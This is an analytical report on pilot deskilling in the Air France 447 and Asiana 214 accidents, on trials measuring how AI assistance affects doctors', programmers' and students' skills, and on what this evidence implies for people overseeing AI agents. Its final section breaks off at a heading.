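Much of the popular belief that pilots have forgotten how to fly rests on two accidents, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013. In each, the crew let an airliner with working engines become dangerously slow. Accident investigators have only one flight to study, and sometimes no surviving crew, whereas an experimenter can warn pilots that a system is about to fail and then test them again.

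### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, according to the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The speed readings went wrong, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

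| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the flying copilot adds full thrust and keeps pulling up |
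| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

All the speed displays recovered within about a minute of the original fault, until the stall disrupted them again. Air France's procedure for unreliable speed readings was to turn off the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed about 3,000 feet, and it stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned it.

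The design of the warning made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow, which silenced the warning while the plane was still stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The copilot who was flying seems to have responded at least twice by pulling up.

The BEA named the copilot's control inputs as a cause, along with the crew's failure to use the procedure, correct the climb in time and recognise the stall. It attributed these failures to factors including surprise, confusing displays, gaps in training and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

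### What the Air France crew had practised

One of those gaps was "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". The copilots had practised approaching a stall in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on an earlier Airbus. They did so at about 10,000 feet and knew the warning was coming. At cruising height, the wings are much closer to the angle that sets off the warning, so a clumsy pull on the stick is more likely to trigger it.

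The copilots could not have learned the skill on ordinary flights either, because airlines have to use the autopilot at cruising heights, where aircraft fly close above one another. So their poor handling in the first minute seems to reflect a skill they never learned more than one they had lost. The captain had practised a simulated stall at 33,000 feet years earlier, but he was out of the cockpit during that minute.

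All three pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. In that exercise, the readings simply disagreed. On the night of the accident, a stream of fault messages appeared, none of which identified the problem, so the crew had to recognise when to use the procedure without having practised doing so.

Decay is a more plausible explanation for the failure to recognise the stall, since pilots learn to recognise stalls in their first hours of training and then rarely need to. BEA pointed out that the safety system relies on pilots keeping this skill anyway. That is risky, given how badly the trainees of 1971 remembered procedures after four months. Another possible explanation is that the pilots didn't notice the stall warning. A different alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning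 began, and people under heavy load often fail to notice sounds.

An internal Air France review found that the flying of long-haul pilots and of pilots trained from scratch was "sometimes poor". The long-haul pilots may have lost some of their skill, and the others may never have acquired it. BEA, the French air accident investigator, allowed for both explanations, writing that training practices limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

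### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The radio beam that normally guides aircraft to that runway was out of service, but the crew could see the runway clearly and had permission to land by eye.

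The aircraft was slightly too high 14 nautical miles out, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, written by a pilot, describes how the crew's mistakes with the automation took it even higher. They then descended steeply, with the autothrottle in a mode that would not correct the speed. The aircraft sank below the proper path and kept slowing down.

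The NTSB listed four crew errors as the probable cause: the crew managed the descent badly, the flying pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were late to abandon the landing. It also blamed the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle, and Boeing's inadequate description of them.

The crew turned off the speed control because they misunderstood the automation. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said they "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". This does not fit any of the four kinds of skill loss well, because pilots had no need to understand the autothrottle's modes before it existed, so it did not take that knowledge away from them.

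Slides by NTSB staff also give evidence of weak hand-flying, describing the flying pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The slides also list this as the pilot's first time outside a simulator flying a visual approach without a guiding beam. That suggests he had never had enough practice at this task, though years of relying on the autopilot could also have weakened his general flying skills.

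Boeing rejected the criticism of its design, pointing out in Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* that pilots had used the system for more than 55 million safe landings. This shows that confusion about the autothrottle very rarely ends in a crash, but it doesn't show how often pilots get confused and realise their mistake in time.

According to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*, the board recommended more manual flying for Asiana's pilots, but also better training on the automation, a review of its design and an alert for aircraft that are getting too low and slow.

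| Accident | What went wrong | Likely kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Sharp nose-up inputs at cruising height | Non-acquisition |
| Air France 447 | Not using the procedure for unreliable speeds | Mostly non-acquisition |
| Air France 447 | Not recognising the stall | Non-acquisition, decay or a lapse of attention |
| Air France 447 | Noticing the climb late | Lapse of attention |
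| Asiana 214 | Poor control of the descent | Non-acquisition or decay |
| Asiana 214 | Turning off speed control by accident | None of the four (misunderstood automation) |
| Asiana 214 | Not watching the airspeed | Lapse of attention |
| Asiana 214 | Abandoning the landing too late | Unclear |

Skill decay could explain two of the eight failures, but both also have other possible explanations. Neither accident is a clear case of pilots never having learned the skill.

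### Why accident reports cannot measure decay

Investigators rarely have an earlier measure of a pilot's skill, which they would need to show that it had declined. The BEA report lists the Air France crew's licences, flying hours and checks, with dates. These records show that the pilots met the standard, but not how precisely they could fly by hand at 35,000 feet, because nobody had tested that.

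Investigators also rarely know how often other crews cope with the same failure. BEA, unusually, examined 17 similar losses of reliable airspeed. Those crews rarely used the procedure either, and many doubted the stall warning, yet earlier incidents of this kind had not taken aircraft far off their flight paths. Failing to use the procedure was common and usually harmless, so the sustained pulling-up is a more likely explanation for what made flight 447 different. Seventeen cases are far too few to show whether pilots were getting worse at handling such failures.

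Hindsight is another problem, because a decision looks worse if it ended in a crash. Carrying on with a landing when the speed or descent is outside the airline's limits seems reckless after Asiana 214, but trained observers on ordinary flights found that crews did so in 97 per cent of such approaches. The aircraft landed within all the normal limits in 87 per cent of them, and in another 10 per cent it landed safely but, for example, slightly too far along the runway. Most of those approaches were probably less extreme than Asiana's, but pilots evidently learn from experience that carrying on usually works.

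BEA tried to guard against hindsight by asking whether a different crew would have reacted the same way. It concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first brief stall warnings too.

### How often manual handling appears in accidents

The observations of ordinary landings come from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports by pilots and others, along with summary data from 9,155 observed flights. It included only accidents and major incidents with final reports available by July 2009, which excludes Air France 447 and Asiana 214.

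At least 16 of the 26 accident reports, or more than 60 per cent, identified an error in manual handling. This is the best available figure for how often such errors contribute to accidents, but it does not apply to air accidents in general, because the group selected accidents that involved the control of the flight path. The group also defined manual handling errors very broadly. They included pulling the wrong way in a stall, mismanaging the autothrottle, failing to monitor the speed, and not taking over because the pilot had not noticed the autopilot disconnect. Some of these are lapses of attention or misunderstandings of the automation.

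The group also interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Nearly all mentioned a possible decline in hand-flying, but few had direct evidence, because companies don't usually collect data on it. The group noted that the industry also rarely records what pilots do well. Aircraft malfunctions occurred on about a fifth of the observed flights, and crews regularly dealt with them without anyone writing a report.

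Later writers have overstated the finding. A 2016 government audit summarised it as showing that weaknesses in pilots' skills had "resulted in increased manual handling errors". The group found many such errors but did not measure whether they were becoming more common.

### How flying became safer while skills may have weakened

Highly computerised cockpits began to spread in the early 1980s, and in 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described the accident rate as the lowest ever. A US industry and government programme set out in 1998 to cut the death rate in commercial flying by 80 per cent, and by 2007 it reported a cut of 83 per cent.

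Automation explains only part of the fall. The group also listed more reliable engines, better simulators and training in teamwork, and devices that warn of high ground or other aircraft. But the fall makes it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

A falling accident rate does not show that pilots' skills are intact, because the rate also depends on how often pilots have to rescue a flight. Suppose older aircraft needed a rescue 100 times in every million flights, and pilots failed once in 100 attempts. That would cause one crash per million flights. If newer aircraft need a rescue only ten times per million flights, pilots could fail five times as often, once in 20 attempts, and the crash rate would still halve to one in every two million flights.

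The share of accidents that involve poor manual handling can also rise without pilots getting any worse. If four of ten accidents involve poor handling, and new warning devices prevent three of the other six, the share rises from 40 to 57 per cent. Weak flying would then look like a growing problem even though the number of such accidents had not changed.

### What regulators did

On 4 January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert on manual flying. It encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying on ordinary flights and in training, but did not require them to.

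In November 2013 the FAA published a rule requiring pilots to practise recovering from stalls, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying departures and arrivals by hand, all in a simulator. The exercises closely match what went wrong on the two flights, but airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general then examined whether the FAA's efforts were working. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the resulting audit, found that the FAA had not checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often since the alert. Officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flying time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

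Auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, as the FAA's advice seemed to suggest, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. Simulator sessions did not always make up for the lack of practice. A pilot who tested other pilots for the FAA said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

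The inspector general asked the FAA for standards to judge whether pilots were getting enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed, but replied that its 2013 rule already addressed this. The inspector general left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that the rule's new exercises would be enough.

ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee, followed up the 2013 working group's findings in *Recommendation 16-10*, which covers airlines' policies for controlling the flight path. In November 2022 the FAA issued fuller guidance, Advisory Circular 120-123, which advises airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand but, like the 2013 alert, is not binding.

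Europe's aviation safety agency had given similar advice in April 2013. Training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control has been part of international standards since 2014. Since December 2019, European rules have also required new pilots to do some of this training in a real aeroplane before they qualify on their first airliner. This mainly addresses the problem of pilots never learning the skill, since a pilot who takes the course at 23 could still lose it by 45.

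Accident counts are a poor way to tell whether these measures have improved hand-flying, because crashes are so rare that the numbers could rise or fall by chance. Airlines could learn more by giving a random sample of pilots the same unannounced test without automation every few years and comparing those whose employers encourage hand-flying with those whose employers don't.

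## Doctors, programmers and students after working with AI

An AI assistant is easy to take away, so it is fairly simple to test what people can do without one. Since about 2024, researchers have been testing this with doctors, programmers and students who had been using AI. Most of these studies involve people who were still learning. The main exceptions are studies of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel), a skill they had practised for years.

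### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

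The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

The study measured unaided detection before and after the tool arrived, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. So anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter could have caused some or all of the drop in detection.

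Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could not fully adjust for this, partly because they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had been referred. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking for adenomas.

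Results from the days with AI also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it in the first. Earlier trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points, so the rate with AI should have risen if the patients had been similar and the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with AI running, or the difference may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

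Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Those trials compared examinations with AI to examinations without it, and regular exposure to AI could have made doctors worse at the unaided ones.

The fall was also very uneven across the four clinics.

| Clinic | Before AI arrived | Without AI, after it arrived | Change in points |
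|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start. An unusually high rate is often partly luck, so it usually drops later even if nobody's skill has changed. The researchers accept that this effect, called regression to the mean, may explain the large falls. It is a weaker explanation for the overall decline, because rises at unlucky clinics should offset falls at lucky ones, and rates didn't rise at any of the four clinics.

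Most of the decline came from the five women doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. With so few doctors, a change in the patients of one or two could greatly affect the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). These growths matter most for preventing cancer, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

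Critics made some of the same points. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists existing trends, differences between the patients and the season as other possible causes. The researchers had argued in their paper that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which usually raise the detection rate. But those patients were also slightly younger, which usually lowers it.

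### Whether the Polish doctors had lost a skill

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. In the second period, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. The drop in the odds is equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. At the average rate in Tatel's meta-analysis, people who stopped practising altogether would lose about 0.24 standard deviations of accuracy in three months. Doctors with decades of experience who were still practising should have lost much less.

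Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to seeing markers on the screen may search less actively without them.

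If that is the reason, the doctors should recover fairly quickly once AI is permanently withdrawn, without retraining. The Polish study could not test this because it did not follow the doctors after AI was withdrawn.

### A Norwegian trial of doctors before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the trial, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

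The table shows the share of 5,013 examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once it was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found no sign that doctors had gained or lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect of using AI on other days, which disappears once doctors stop using it.

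The trial is less reassuring about experienced doctors than it first appears. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. AI also had no measurable effect on their detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

The less experienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret because doctors at that stage are normally still improving, and an average of 17 months separated their examinations in the first phase from those in the last. AI could have slowed their progress without pushing them below their starting level. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it could not show whether this happened. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

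Two other studies of colonoscopy found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained without it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training with AI kept doctors from acquiring the skill, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, who may have differed in talent or teaching.

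### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers on a package none of them had used, so any harm would be a failure to learn a new skill rather than the loss of an old one. The 52 participants used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly gave half the participants an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

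The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. This is a fairly large effect (*d* = 0.74), but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though both the paper and the summary describe it as 17 per cent lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points.

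The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The paper does not show that AI makes you slower or dumber, although the software engineer Sean Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof of both. The AI group was no slower, and the quiz covered a package that participants had first seen less than an hour before.

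The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. People without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice for those questions.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
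|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But they chose how to use the assistant, and more capable or curious programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. To show that asking for explanations preserves learning, researchers would have to assign people at random to do it. The groups were also very small, and the 86 per cent is the average of two people's scores.

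The assistant in the experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which can do more of the work without the user having to think of a question. Their experiment did not test this, or whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment close to the thought experiment of Macnamara and colleagues, in which some learners practise with AI and others without it, and then everyone works alone. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part, in sessions covering about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades.

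According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, each session reviewed material the students had already covered in class. Students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. One randomly chosen group could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another could use GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped design. A third group had no AI. All students then took an exam with no notes, books or AI.

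| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the average score of the group without AI, not percentage points. If that group averaged 50 out of 100, the GPT Base group's average would have been 17 per cent lower, or 41.5.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, GPT Tutor gave students hints rather than answers. Students often asked GPT Base for a solution and copied it, while those with GPT Tutor were more likely to ask for help or try to answer themselves. This fits the multiplication experiment at Vanderbilt, in which weaker pupils learned less when they read answers from a calculator than when they worked them out.

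The hints may not fully explain the difference between the two chatbots. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students also copied flawed answers from GPT Base. Some may therefore have learned wrong methods, which is mis-skilling rather than non-acquisition. GPT Tutor's students did far better during practice, so it may have given more accurate help as well as withholding the answers.

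GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but did not improve exam scores, even though students using it did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were helping. Students using GPT Base would not have corrected that impression, because they did not think they had learned less.

The result is worse than those of most calculator trials, but a chatbot can solve the whole problem, while a pupil with a calculator usually still has to decide which calculation to do. The trial tested students soon after practice, so it can't show whether the gap lasted. A smaller 2025 trial by Barcaui did find a lasting disadvantage in how well undergraduates retained what they had studied with ChatGPT.

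### About ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

Students who use AI in class may simply be missing practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and three colleagues tested whether adults also do worse on basic skills immediately after using AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised trials.

In the first trial, people were given 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant running on GPT-5 for the first 12, and could get a correct answer by typing as little as "answer?". The group then lost access to it without warning for the last three. The second trial was similar but began with a short test, and the third used reading questions like those in American college entrance exams. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. The table shows results for the last three problems, which everyone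 did without AI.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second trial, they based exclusions on the opening test, which everyone took without AI. The effect fell by more than half, from a *d* of −0.45 to −0.20, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

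*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several experiments of this kind, summarises the three trials as showing an effect of about −0.42. That matches the effect in the reading trial, the smallest of the three. The second fractions trial, which was the largest and was better controlled than the first, found an effect half that size.

In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This may not be further evidence that hints are safer, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had AI. Access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their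 fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated than average. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, although the groups' scores on the opening test did not differ significantly.

Adults don't forget how to add fractions in ten to fifteen minutes. The researchers suggest that AI changes how long people expect a problem to take, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that it keeps them from finding out what they can do. On this view, much of the harm is that people give up sooner.

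Skipping, a rough sign of giving up, seems to explain a substantial part of the harm but not all of it. Among problems that people attempted, the AI group solved about 71 per cent in the first trial, 79 per cent in the second and 83 per cent in the third, which tested reading, compared with about 83, 83 and 90 per cent for the other group. Leaving out skipped problems shrinks the gap from 17 points to 12 in the first trial, from 6 to 4 in the second and from 13 to 7 in the third.

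The rest could also reflect a lack of effort, because a careless attempt counts as wrong just as a skipped problem does. Participants had little reason to push themselves, since their pay did not depend on how many answers they got right. Or the rest could come from practice, since people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen the correct answer whenever they made a mistake. A trial that paid for each correct answer would help separate the two explanations, because money should restore effort but not make up for missed practice.

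The trials also depended on people following an instruction not to use other help. Shen and Tamkin ran their first pilot on an online platform for paid participants, and 35 per cent of the group told not to use AI used it anyway. They later moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. In the fractions trials, undetected cheating on the last three problems could have raised either group's scores.

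### Experiments that found little harm or a benefit

Some people have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes tested 211 students on new material after a study session with or without access to AI. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. For comparison, the study session raised the scores of students without access by about one standard deviation.

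The students with AI scored higher than the others but did not think they knew more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin saw the same pattern. As in their study, the students chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may not be due to how they used it.

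The first test may overstate the benefit, because students who had been given AI were more likely to break the rules during it. If some of them used AI during the test, that help would account for part of the result.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people working on mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with none, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. Participants could not ask ChatGPT to answer a different problem or do their work for them, so the study tested AI more as a writer of teaching materials than as an assistant.

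Other experiments found little or no difference in learning. In 2025, Fan and colleagues gave some of their 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay task. Those participants wrote better essays, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports no detectable difference between the groups in how much they had learned or could apply elsewhere. An experiment this small could have missed a modest harm or benefit.

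*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar near-null result with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none, then alone again. Those with cheap help asked for it more often. From the first phase to the last, the average rate of reward rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 among those with expensive help and 1.32 among those with cheap help. This ordering would be expected if AI displaces practice, but the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 is weak evidence because it was not significant at the usual threshold, even in a one-tailed test. All three groups improved, so none lost skill on average.

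These results conflict less with the findings of harm than they seem to. GPT Base and the assistant in the fractions trials could do the exact task that people would later face alone, and most people in the second fractions trial let the assistant do it. Students who benefited tended to use AI for explanations, much as they might use a teacher. Trials that let people choose how to use AI, as most of these did, are a better guide to how people will use a new product when they are in a hurry than trials that tell them to use it well.

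Almost all of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students came to spend less time on the problems and built less knowledge from them. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so other changes over those years could have contributed, but those changes would have to affect the easily delegated problems more than the rest.

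No randomised trial has tested whether months of using AI erode a skill people already had. The Norwegian before-and-after trial comes closest, and it found no clear loss.

### The main studies compared

| Study | Design | Kind of loss it could show | Result without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, 19 doctors | Decay or lapse of attention | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No comparison group; patients changed |
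| Pedersen and colleagues | Before, during and after, 13 doctors | Decay or non-acquisition | No significant change | No comparison group; could miss a moderate loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised, 52 programmers | Non-acquisition | Quiz score of 50% against 67% | Small; tested immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Randomised, nearly 1,000 students | Non-acquisition, perhaps mis-skilling | 17% lower with GPT Base; no clear change with GPT Tutor | The chatbots differed in more than one way |
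| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | Three randomised trials, 1,222 adults | Missed practice or reduced effort | *d* from −0.20 to −0.45 | Minutes of use; no reward for correct answers |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Randomised, 211 students | Non-acquisition | 0.27 standard deviations higher | Possible cheating on the first test |
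| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Randomised, logic puzzles | Non-acquisition | Smaller gains with cheap AI help, but not clearly | Imprecise; short-term |

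## What the evidence implies for people overseeing capable AI

Most experiments on AI and skill take the assistant away and then have people do the task themselves. People who oversee AI at work instead keep the AI, let it do most of the task, and remain responsible for the result.

Some software companies already work this way. In documents filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, according to Infobae's October 2026 story on the filing.

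### The tasks of an overseer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out many steps on its own, to speed up an online shop's payment system. She has to specify the task, including things that seem too obvious to mention, such as not charging anyone twice. When the agent finishes, she checks the result by reading the code and running tests. A week later, refunds slowly begin to rise, and someone has to notice. She then has to find the cause, which may not be the agent's change. Finally, she has to stop the agent and undo its work, or take over and write the fix herself.

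The research on older tools covers some of these tasks much better than others.

| Task | Older evidence | How strongly it bears on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Pupils taught with calculators did no worse at problem solving; the Asiana 214 crew turned off speed control without realising it | Weakly, because older tools need only short, standard instructions |
| Checking the result | Students accepted large errors from rigged calculators | Fairly strongly for too little checking, weakly for lost skill |
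| Noticing that something is wrong | Monitoring pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts | Strongly, as a problem of attention |
| Diagnosing the problem | Airline pilots struggled with navigation and some false instrument readings | Moderately, because there were only 16 pilots and no earlier scores |
| Stopping or taking over | People did worse by hand after automation failed | Fairly strongly for taking over, weakly for stopping |

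The biggest gap in the evidence is about specifying the task. A driver gives a GPS device a destination and a pilot gives an autopilot an altitude, and neither has to explain what counts as a good result. The closest parallel is the Asiana crew's mistake of giving the automation an instruction whose effect they did not understand. This mistake is easier to make with an AI agent, because almost any request in ordinary language leaves something out.

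An engineer can usually stop more easily than a pilot. She can often restore yesterday's version of the software and spend a day finding the fault, while a pilot has to keep flying. Taking over from AI in ordinary programming may therefore be easier than the research on pilots suggests. That research is more relevant to an agent that sends emails or moves money, because restoring old code doesn't undo those actions.

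### How much human work remains

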